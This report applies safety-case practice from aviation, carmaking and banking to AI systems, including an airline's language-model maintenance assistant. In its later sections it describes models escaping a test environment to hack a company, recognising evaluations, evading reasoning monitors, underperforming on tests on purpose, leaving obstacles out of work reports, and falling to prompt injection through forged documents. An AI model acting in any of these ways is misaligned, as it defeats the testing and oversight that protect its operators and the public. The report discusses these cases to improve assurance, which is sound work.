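Researchers would learn more by planting known flaws in a sound safety case, such as a missing claim or a test report for the wrong model version. They could then count the flaws each person or language model found and the false alarms each raised.

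## Independent review and re-approval after changes

The people who write a safety case usually want it to be accepted, so aviation, carmaking and banking all have someone else check the work. A later change to the model can invalidate the reviewers' approval.

### Who checks and what they can block

Under DO-178C, the independent checker can be another person or a tool that does an equivalent check. Quality assurance staff must also have the authority to get problems corrected. These people work for the developer, and only the FAA or EASA can approve the aircraft. Both agencies can legally refuse. The FAA also lets some of a manufacturer's employees make findings on its behalf, so its decision may rest partly on checks by people the applicant pays.

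ISO 26262:2018 calls its independent checks confirmation measures. They include reviews of key documents, an audit of the process and an assessment of whether the product achieves functional safety. The required independence of the assessor rises with the ASIL:

| ASIL | Functional safety assessment |
|---|---|
| A | Not required |
| B | Recommended, by someone other than the author of the work (I0) |
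| C | Required, by someone from another team with a different direct superior (I2) |
| D | Required, by someone from a department or company with separate management, resources and release authority (I3) |

The car's battery gauge network is rated ASIL C and needs an assessor from another team. In the driverless taxi, the same network is rated ASIL D and needs an assessor from another department or company. The hazard analysis needs an I3 review whatever the ASIL, which makes sense because a mistake there could set the ASIL too low.

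The assessor recommends acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection. After a rejection, the carmaker must fix the problems and repeat the assessment, but only because it has adopted the standard or signed a contract that requires it to do so. A European approval authority can legally refuse to approve the vehicle type. In the United States, nobody approves the car before sale, although the regulator can order a recall.

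Banks often divide the work into three lines of defence: the staff who build and use a model, the risk function (including the validators), and internal audit. The BIS, an international organisation of central banks, classes risk management, compliance and internal audit as control functions, which have responsibilities independent of management.

The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance does not use the term "three lines of defence". Under the guidance, the quality of validation depends more on the rigour of the review than on organisational structure, and internal audit mainly judges whether the bank's model risk practices work. The 2011 text explicitly gave control staff authority to restrict a model's use. The 2026 version mentions only the "standing and influence" to effect change, so the bank's own policy determines what validators can block. JPMorgan had a separate review group, but it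 still approved the flawed value-at-risk model. A supervisor can refuse to let a bank use its own model to calculate regulatory capital, but no outside body approves an ordinary credit score.

### The same roles inside a model developer

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable models. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet them. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code, a developer allocates four responsibilities, three of which resemble the lines of defence:

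| Responsibility | Who can hold it | Nearest role in a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Executives who run research or product development | First line |
| Support and monitoring | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or product development | Second line |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit, for example, with an audit team and outside help as appropriate | Third line |
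| Oversight | A board committee or an independent council | Board |

A developer that follows this arrangement, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed to have met the measure, but it may choose another arrangement. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets the rules and focuses on the four responsibilities because they most need clarification. It relates them to good practice in other safety-critical industries and gives developers a checklist. The report is mainly a legal analysis, so it can help a developer assign the roles but cannot show how many mistakes the people in them will catch.

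The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests a similar scheme in which the head of research reports to the chief executive, while the risk and audit chiefs report to the board or its committees. This reporting line protects the risk chief better than a job title alone, because the chief executive may be the most eager to release the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also rates developers on whether they have a risk officer, internal audit and a board risk committee.

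The code's measure on responsibilities does not explicitly give any of the four roles the power to stop a release. This is weaker than effective challenge, which requires the standing to force changes. Anyone reviewing a developer should ask who can delay a launch, which document gives them that power, and whether they have ever used it.

### Testing the transfer

The EU's code of practice has no approval step. A developer gives the EU's AI Office its report on a model's risks by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if it is acting in good faith and has supplied an interim report. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. In extreme cases it could also restrict, withdraw or recall models, according to a Commission spokesman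 quoted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). These powers resemble the American car regulator's more than the FAA's.

The rules before release are less clear. Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate a model before release, but *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the Act generally exempts testing at that stage. This exemption left it uncertain how far the Act applied when OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that fewer than a third of risk assessment provisions in those jurisdictions apply to a model before release.

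According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August. Under the code, a developer's report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The Office can ask for more, and it should, because if graders had mis-scored 10% of the outputs, five random samples would contain none of those errors 59% of the time.

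Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that developers do not have to disclose some important decisions as decisions, such as when to stop testing. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds limited visibility into how developers escalate and respond to biological risk findings. Both gaps matter for independent review because a reviewer who sees only the final results can't tell which warnings the developer dismissed. An aviation authority normally sees the applicant's software plans early enough to object to them.

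The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and Uuk gives about 40 for the safety unit. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter recommended 100, assuming that the rules would cover 5 to 15 developers. Current staffing would leave roughly three to eight people per developer. The experts also warned that the Act's threshold for training computation might capture hundreds of models within a few years.

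So developers can copy the internal roles fairly directly, but the outside authority has no equivalent of a certificate it can withhold. Its powers after release provide partial replacement evidence at best, because they take effect only after people are using the model.

### Rules for re-approval

In aviation, a company classifies each change to an approved design as major or minor. The authority must approve major changes, but the company may approve minor ones through a procedure the authority has accepted. For software, engineers do a change impact analysis, tracing the change through requirements, code, data flow, timing and memory. They then verify the changed parts and everything the change could affect. If a programmer corrects a unit conversion, for example, engineers might find from the trace links that 40 of 3,000 tests need to be rerun.

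Retraining can alter every parameter of a neural network at once, and without traceability inside the network, engineers cannot identify any behaviour as unaffected. Change impact analysis therefore cannot limit how much of the network to retest, although it still applies directly to the surrounding code.

UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, governs vehicle software updates in countries that apply it, including European Union members but not the United States. A carmaker needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its update management system. For each update, it must identify the software versions, assess whether the update affects safety or an approved function, and record the result. If the update affects the type approval, the carmaker must go back to the approval authority before releasing it.

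The regulation defines software as digital data and instructions, which covers a network's parameters as well as its code. It doesn't set a test for a retrained network, so the carmaker still has to justify its own test. A model on a supplier's server is a harder case, because its behaviour can change without any update reaching the car.

Banks have looser triggers for renewed review. Under the Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance, a change to the model, a meaningful drop in performance or a new use can each prompt further analysis or a revised model. Changes in customers, products or markets can do the same, even if the model is unchanged. Aviation's rules for design changes would not cover those by themselves.

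The EU code includes triggers of both kinds. A developer must update its report if further training, new tools or more computation per answer materially undermines the case that the risks are acceptable. Incidents, near misses and better test methods can also require an update. If the developer changed the model deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment before releasing the change.

### What survives three changes

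Suppose a carmaker retrains its pedestrian detector with new night images. Suppose also that a bank adds "keep the summary under 100 words" to the prompt of its complaint summariser, and the supplier later replaces the underlying language model without telling the bank.

| Change | Evidence that survives | Evidence to produce again |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Hazard assessment, ASIL, requirements, tests of unchanged code, checks on old data still in use | Checks on the new data, training record, all tests of the model, checks after conversion to the car's hardware, joint failure rates with any monitor |
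| Edited prompt | Purpose, risk rating, access controls, research on the base model | Tests of the summaries, error rates of the automated judge, the rate at which staff catch mistakes |
| Replaced model | Purpose, risk rating, access controls, test calls and their human labels | All of the above for the prompt, plus the review of the base model and tests of the settings |

The remaining evidence stays valid only if the change does not alter the function or operating domain. If the carmaker also wanted the detector to work on motorways, it would have to reopen the hazard assessment.

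The safety case described earlier specifies model version 4, so its 3,700 staged encounters are not direct evidence about version 5. If the carmaker recorded them, it can replay them with little effort, but staging a few thousand new encounters would avoid reusing a test set, which was the runway sign team's problem.

A shorter summary may leave out the refund a customer asked for, even though the prompt edit looks harmless. The bank should rerun its test calls after every edit. It measured the automated judge's accuracy on longer summaries, so staff also need to grade a new sample of shorter ones by hand to check the judge again. If an edit only corrects a spelling mistake, an automatic rerun with a small human check would probably be enough.

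### A regression test for the retrained detector

A regression test repeats old tests to see whether a change has broken something that used to work. In this invented example, the carmaker runs both versions on the same 10,000 independent images of pedestrians:

| | Old version found the person | Old version missed the person |
|---|---|---|
| New version found the person | 9,850 | 70 |
| New version missed the person | 50 | 30 |

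The old version missed 100 people and the new one missed 80, but this 20% improvement could be due to chance. The new version found 70 people the old one missed, and missed 50 the old one found. If the versions were equally good, the 120 images on which they differ would split at least this unevenly about 8% of the time.

Suppose the images include 200 people in wheelchairs. The old version missed four of them, and the new version missed the same four and 20 others, raising the miss rate from 2% to 12%. The carmaker should reject the new version even though its overall result is better. Its release rule therefore needs a limit on misses for each important group and condition, which engineers should set before seeing the results. They should also examine every image in which the new version missed a person the old one detected.

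### When the supplier changes the model

The bank's best protection against unannounced replacement of the model is a contract that fixes the model version, requires notice of changes, and keeps the old version available while the bank tests the new one. The EU code does not provide these protections. Under the code, a developer sends updated reports to the AI Office and publishes summaries of them only where that helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. A change could also be too small to require a new report and still spoil the bank's own summaries.

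The bank therefore needs its own monitoring. Suppose 4% of summaries normally omit what the customer asked for, and staff check a new random sample of 200 each week. They would find eight omissions on average. If the bank investigates whenever they find 14 or more in a week, it will have about one or two false alarms a year. If a replacement model doubles the omission rate to 8%, the check has a 74% chance of detecting the increase in the first week and a 93% chance within two.

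With a larger sample, the test would detect smaller changes, but it would still miss a new fault that staff were not looking for, such as summaries that became less accurate for callers with strong accents. The bank should therefore also record the version identifier the supplier returns with each answer. If the identifier changes, or the supplier does not provide one, the bank can't assume that last month's validation applies to today's model.

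### Frozen models and drift

The aviation industry's draft standard currently allows only frozen models. A certificate applies to a fixed design, but a model that learned in flight could change from the one that was approved, and two aircraft of the same type could behave differently. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) explains that authorities could not approve each new version of such a model, so they would have to approve the learning mechanism instead. There is no accepted way to show that every model a mechanism might produce will be safe.

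Freezing a network delays corrections to it. If airports introduce a new sign that the runway network misreads, every aircraft will keep misreading it until the manufacturer retrains the network and gets the change approved. If 200 aircraft each passed one such sign a day, they would encounter it about 36,000 times in a six-month wait. The expense of approval also encourages manufacturers to combine several improvements into one release, which delays the first of them.

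A frozen model can still become unreliable when its surroundings change. In data drift, the inputs change, as when a flying school moves its electric training aircraft to a colder region. In concept drift, the right answer for the same input changes. For instance, after a rise in mortgage rates, applicants with the same income and debts may default more often.

EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect drift, declining performance and unexpected behaviour in service. To answer, an operator would need to keep at least these records:

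| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Version of the model, prompt, settings and data processing | Which results belong to which version |
| Measurements of the inputs, such as temperature or image blur | Movement towards the edge of the operating domain |
| Outputs, monitor alarms and human overrides | A change in the model's behaviour or in how far people trust it |
| Correct answers found later, and the number of uses | The actual error rate |

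Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. When a supplier hosts the model, the contract should therefore specify who keeps each record and for how long.

Correct answers cost the most to collect, but an operator needs them because some changes don't show up in the inputs. The flying school could notice colder batteries from the inputs alone, but the bank's applicants would look the same before and after the rate rise. Only their repayments would show that the model's predictions had become too optimistic.

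## Applying the mapping to a general-purpose language model

Suppose an airline's maintenance department builds a troubleshooting assistant on a supplier's language model. A licensed technician enters the aircraft's registration, a fault code and the symptoms. Ordinary software finds relevant passages in the approved maintenance manuals and sends them to the model, which suggests what to check and in what order. The technician decides what to do, does the work and signs for it. The example and its figures are invented.

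### Scope and hazards

The component consists of the model version, its standing instructions and settings, the search software and the manuals. A change to any of them could make old test results unreliable.

None of the main standards covers this component. DO-178C applies to software on board aircraft, ISO/PAS 8800 applies to road vehicles, and the Federal Reserve's guidance excludes generative AI. The closest text is EASA's September 2026 paper, which discusses AI tools that approved aviation organisations use. It has no legal force, so the airline would still have to ask its authority what evidence to provide. On EASA's draft scale, the assistant is Level 1B because it helps a person choose.

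The hazard assessment works as it would for any other tool. If the assistant gives no answer, the technician opens the manual and loses a few minutes. A wrong answer is worse. For example, if the assistant suggests the procedure for an old hydraulic valve when the aircraft has a newer one, the technician could leave a fitting loose, and the aircraft could lose hydraulic pressure in flight.

The airline defines a serious error as a suggestion that could leave an aircraft unsafe or injure someone if a technician followed it. The definition should also cover omissions, because an answer with five correct steps is dangerous if it leaves out the first step of releasing the pressure. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) counts an answer as a factual error if it contradicts an authoritative source or omits something a competent expert would consider critical.

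### What 3,000 clean tests show

Engineers from outside the project grade the assistant's answers to 3,000 typical queries and find no serious errors. By the 3/*n* rule, the 95% upper limit on the rate of serious errors is 1 in 1,000, or about 200 a year at 200,000 queries a year. The true number could be much lower, or zero.

Technicians will catch some of the errors:

| Share of errors caught | Serious errors that could get through each year |
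|---|---|
| 95% | 10 |
| 80% | 40 |
| 46%, as with the very experienced radiologists described earlier | 108 |

The airline has to measure its own catch rate. If it planted 100 wrong suggestions and technicians caught 95, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 89%, which would let about 22 errors through. The errors may also be alike. If the model misreads one table in a manual, it may repeat the mistake whenever the fault covered by that table comes up, and technicians who have seen the answer several times may stop questioning it.

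The airline would need 30,000 clean tests to bring the limit down to one undetected error a year with a 95% catch rate. Grading the answers would take 5,000 hours at ten minutes each, or about three years of one engineer's work. A large airline could afford this, but it would have to repeat much of the work whenever the model changed.

### When verification can replace qualification

Under EASA's principle, a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. The technician's signature does not meet that condition by itself. A technician can open the cited page to confirm that a suggested step is in the manual, but not that the assistant has included every important step. For full verification, the technician would have to work out the checks from the manual before seeing the suggestion and then compare the two, which would give the airline a second opinion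 but save no time.

To save time, the airline would have to rely on some outputs without fully verifying them, so it would need to qualify the tool in proportion to the risk. It could lower that risk by having the model return only references to procedures. Ordinary code would check that each procedure exists, is current and applies to that aircraft, then display the manual's own text. This would prevent the model from inventing a tightening torque, but the model could still pick the wrong procedure and lead the technician to replace a healthy pump. A functional test after the repair would usually expose that mistake, but might not if the fault was intermittent.

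EASA also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests asking whether the person's role is realistic in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. A technician who checks every reference on a quiet afternoon may not do so at four in the morning with a flight due out at six. The airline should therefore plant some of its wrong suggestions during night shifts.

### The completed mapping

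The table assumes that the airline has adopted the design that returns references only.

| Requirement | Source tradition | Verdict | Evidence for the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess what wrong and missing outputs could cause | Aviation | Direct counterpart | Hazard assessment covering each aircraft type |
| Set the level of rigour from the consequences | Aviation | Replacement evidence | Tool qualification level agreed with the authority, since DALs apply to functions of the aircraft |
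| Write requirements detailed enough to code from | Aviation | Direct counterpart for ordinary code; replacement evidence for the model | Rules on forbidden suggestions, plus test queries with answers from the manuals |
| Trace behaviour to requirements | Aviation | Replacement evidence for single answers; no counterpart for the model as a whole | A checked reference for every suggestion |
| Measure structural coverage | Aviation | Direct counterpart for ordinary code; no counterpart for learned behaviour | Coverage report for the search and checking software |
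| Control the data | Automotive | Direct counterpart for the manuals; no counterpart for the supplier's training data | Version records and checks that manuals are complete |
| Look for triggering conditions | Automotive | Direct counterpart | Tests with similar part numbers, modified aircraft and misspelled symptoms |
| Show that errors are rare enough | Automotive | Replacement evidence | 3,000 graded answers, with the resulting limit of 1 in 1,000 |
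| Give reviewers power to force changes | Banking | Direct counterpart | Engineers outside the project who can withdraw the assistant |
| Compare outputs with what later happened | Banking | Direct counterpart | Records of which repair cleared the fault and whether the fault came back |
| Reassess after a change | Aviation | Direct counterpart for ordinary code; replacement evidence for the model | Fixed model version, with all tests of its answers rerun after an update |
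| Resist deliberate misuse | Security practice | Additional test | Attempts to get forbidden suggestions, and limits on what the assistant can access |

Comparing the assistant's diagnoses with later repairs provides better evidence than the Wells Fargo tests could for a complaint summariser, because a summary makes no prediction to check against later events. A fault that returns two days after a repair suggests a misdiagnosis, although the mistake may not have been the assistant's.

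The reference check is also only partial evidence. *Building Trust in the Skies* (Iyengar, Tiselska and colleagues, 2026) describes a question-answering system built on 68,681 American accident records. The system stores the records in a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relationships between them. A language model turns each question into a database query, and the answer is supposed to come only from the records the query finds. An investigator can inspect the query and the records, but has neither to inspect when the model answers from memory.

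Such an answer can be traceable but incomplete. The records may call one aircraft type "B737-800", "737-800" or "Boeing 737-800". Iyengar and colleagues wrote software to flag likely matches, but in this version people still had to merge them. If nobody did, a search could return the records under one name and miss the rest. The airline's assistant could likewise cite a real procedure but miss a newer bulletin that lists the part under another name.

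### No complete specification

Nobody can write down the right answer to every maintenance query, because two experienced technicians may start with different checks and both be right. So testers may disagree about whether the language model's output is correct, whereas testers of a pedestrian detector can usually agree on whether a picture contains a person.

The airline can specify more easily what the assistant must never do, such as suggesting that a technician bypass a safety pin. Such rules matter because an assistant can do what the user wants and still be unsafe. Khlaaf argues that value alignment, which aims to make a system act on human intentions and values, is a kind of system requirement and cannot replace a safety assessment. Suppose a technician asks for the quickest way to clear a warning, and the assistant suggests resetting a computer. The reset clears the warning, but the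 hydraulic pump is still leaking and the aircraft is now less safe.

Putting a rule in the model's standing instructions does not ensure that the model will follow it. Feakins and colleagues report that such instructions have been compared to a fox guarding a henhouse, though they add that monitoring and instructions have had some early success outside cars. The airline has stronger evidence that a rule will be followed where ordinary code can enforce it, as with the reference check.

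### An open-ended operating domain

The airline can require a registration and a fault code from a fixed list, but the box for symptoms accepts any text. A technician might use it to ask about another airline's aircraft, or about a solvent splashed in someone's eye. Zhou counts advice outside a feature's declared scope as a risk even if the advice is technically correct. The airline should test whether the assistant redirects such questions and whether it wrongly refuses ordinary ones, as one model did when asked to stop the car in the driving experiment described earlier.

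The domain can also change without anyone noticing, for instance if the manuals for a new aircraft type use unfamiliar fault codes.

### Evidence held by the supplier

Feakins and colleagues distinguish "upstream" assurance of the general model from "downstream" assurance of its use. The airline can do the downstream work but has little access to what upstream assurance requires. It did not choose the training data or see the training record, and it probably can't inspect the parameters. It could fine-tune the model (train it further) on its own repair records. But Feakins and colleagues cite research showing that fine-tuning on seemingly harmless data can have unintended effects, so the supplier's safety tests would no longer be direct evidence about the airline's version.

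Suppliers publish some of their evidence in system cards, which need careful reading. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for instance, reports error rates on deliberately difficult conversations and states that they do not represent ordinary use. OpenAI ran those tests without the extra safeguards that surround the released product. The results help compare models, but the airline cannot use them to estimate its assistant's error rate. OpenAI also corrected the card's scores on a health benchmark on 22 September, 19 days after publication, because it had misconfigured the test. An airline that cites a system card in its safety case should record the card's date and check for corrections.

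Outside testers sometimes get access that customers do not. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions that had the same underlying model but different safeguards. Versions with full production safeguards refused a set of harmful biology requests throughout, but an early version with one layer of safeguards switched off rarely refused them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all. Customers who tested only the finished product could not have seen how much its refusals depended on that one layer.

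SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the model's release. The report is useful independent evidence about biological misuse, but it does not cover hydraulic pumps. The airline should ask which model version and safeguards each outside test covered, then test the exact configuration it will use.

### Deliberate misuse

Most of the methods in this mapping deal with mistakes and natural variation, whereas security deals with people who look for weaknesses. Khlaaf warns against confusing safety with security, although she accepts that a security threat can also be a safety hazard. A test sample can show that typical queries rarely cause serious errors, but an attacker will choose an unusual one. Suppose a certain phrase makes the assistant approve an unsafe shortcut, and technicians would normally use it once in a million queries. If someone posts the phrase in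 a staff group chat, the assistant could approve the shortcut every night.

Attackers can also hide instructions in documents, such as a forged service bulletin, and the model may follow them instead of the airline's. OpenAI reports in the GPT-6 Astra card that the model resisted 99.79% of such attacks in its automated tests, up from 96.23%. At that rate, about two of 1,000 attempts would succeed, and real attackers would reuse the ones that worked. The airline should therefore also control who can add documents. If the assistant cannot edit maintenance records or release an aircraft, successful attacks will do less damage.

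### Harms that belong to no single function

Aviation assesses hazards function by function, but some harms from a general-purpose model involve several functions at once. Suppose the airline also uses the model to write training courses for its technicians. If the model is wrong about a valve, the same mistake could appear in both the troubleshooting advice and the course, and the technicians who are supposed to catch it would have been taught it. If the two tools were assessed separately, the assessors could assume in each case that properly trained technicians would notice the error.

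Technicians who rely on the assistant for years may also get slower at finding faults without it, even if every suggestion is correct. No test of the model would reveal this, but the airline could measure it by having each technician find a few faults a year unaided.

### Models that recognise tests

Test results are useful only if the model behaves the same way in service. According to the highlights of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness (recognising that it is being tested) than GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces these highlights and argues that similar scores on alignment tests may hide a decline, because the tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them.

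The problem affects more than one supplier's models. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 also often recognised tests. OpenAI acknowledges in a research post that this awareness has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations.

In the worst case, a model makes no serious errors on the tests it recognises, whatever it would do in service. If it recognises a share *r* of *n* tests, only the others provide evidence, and the upper limit becomes

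3 ÷ ((1 − *r*) × *n*)

For the airline, the limit would rise from 200 errors a year to 400 if the model recognised half the 3,000 tests, and to 2,000 if it recognised 90%. If it recognised every test, there would be no limit, and running more tests of the same kind would not help.

Nobody can measure *r* reliably. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI counts cases of "verbalized metagaming", in which the model's written reasoning mentions how people will grade, reward or monitor it. This count misses any recognition that the model does not write down. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI added to the earlier card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

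This evidence comes mostly from tests of whether a model follows rules or deceives people. It does not show that a model would diagnose a hydraulic fault differently in a test, and a query copied from the airline's logs would look much like a real one. The airline can reduce the remaining difference between test and real queries with a silent trial, in which the assistant receives live queries for several months and records its suggestions without showing them to technicians. The technicians' diagnoses would then be independent of the model's. The trial would not show how technicians respond to wrong suggestions, so the airline would still need to insert some deliberately.

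A more relevant finding on the card is that, in OpenAI's alignment tests, the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from reports on their work. If the assistant could not open a manual page, it might answer without saying so. Ordinary software should therefore show the technician which documents the assistant retrieved.

### Capability thresholds and design assurance levels

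Some AI developers grade models by their dangerous capabilities. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. Its High threshold covers capabilities that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and its Critical threshold covers those that could introduce unprecedented ones.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, explains that a Critical rating for cybersecurity means the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI gave both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, this rating in November, along with a High rating for biology and chemistry. Only Astra reached High for self-improvement.

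These ratings resemble DALs because a higher one calls for more precautions, but they measure something else:

| | Capability threshold | Design assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| What it grades | What a model could do | What a function's failure would cause |
| Effect of a new use | None, if the model and its tools stay the same | May raise or lower the level |
| What a higher grade requires | Stronger safeguards against misuse and harmful behaviour by the model | More development and checking work |
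| Who sets it | The developer, under its own framework | The applicant, subject to the authority's approval |

If the airline switched its assistant from Sol to Astra, the model's self-improvement rating would rise, but a wrong suggestion about a valve would be just as dangerous. If the airline kept Sol but let it operate the valve in flight, Sol's capability ratings would stay the same, but the function would need a DAL based on what a wrong command could do. A model with a low capability rating can still be unfit for maintenance work, and a more capable model may make fewer mistakes.

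A model's ability to recognise tests also affects the two grades differently. A capability rating depends partly on tests, so a model that deliberately did badly on them could be rated too low. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when testers pushed it to do so. Engineers assign a DAL before they test the component, so the model's behaviour in tests cannot lower the DAL.

The frameworks can change faster than aviation standards. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its framework after Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A safety case that cites a capability rating should therefore name the versions of both the framework and the model. Ratings from different developers are not interchangeable, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind use their own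 frameworks and levels.

### Whether to assess the use or the model first

Khlaaf proposes defining each intended use first and assessing its risks separately. She calls it unproductive to assume that developers must begin by evaluating a general model on every conceivable task. The assessor describes the operating domain under five headings: the application, the people involved, the ways harm could arise, protected characteristics such as age or disability, and the assets at stake. They then look for hazards under each heading and rate their severity and probability.

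The maintenance assistant shows the strength of this approach. Once the airline had specified the task, users and manuals, it could define a serious error and fill in most of the table. Khlaaf's headings can also lead the airline to questions it might miss if it worked from a list of functions. Under protected characteristics, for example, it might ask whether technicians who describe symptoms in a second language get worse suggestions. However, Khlaaf leaves how to estimate each hazard's probability to future work, and those estimates are the hardest part of the airline's case.

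The argument for assessing general capabilities separately is that some dangers exist before anyone has chosen a use for the model. The OpenAI models that escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face were not part of a customer's product. OpenAI's framework required safeguards for Astra even inside the company, because of the model's cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously. Having thousands of customers test the same model for cyberattack skills would also be wasteful, and few of them would have the expertise.

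A supporter of Khlaaf could reply that testing a model is itself a use with its own operating domain, so an assessor could have listed the test's network connections and assessed the hazards of an escape. This is fair, but the assessor would also have needed evidence of the model's general capabilities to judge whether it could break through the test's boundaries, because a stronger model could get around restrictions that would contain a weaker one.

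Khlaaf wrote in March 2023, before developers had models that could find and exploit unknown flaws without guidance. Her order of work still suits the airline, which controls how the model is used and knows far more about hydraulic pumps than the model's supplier does. The supplier, however, has to assess capabilities first, because it runs the model before any customer does. The airline can include the supplier's assessment in its own safety case as an assumption tied to a particular model version, and reopen the case when that version changes.
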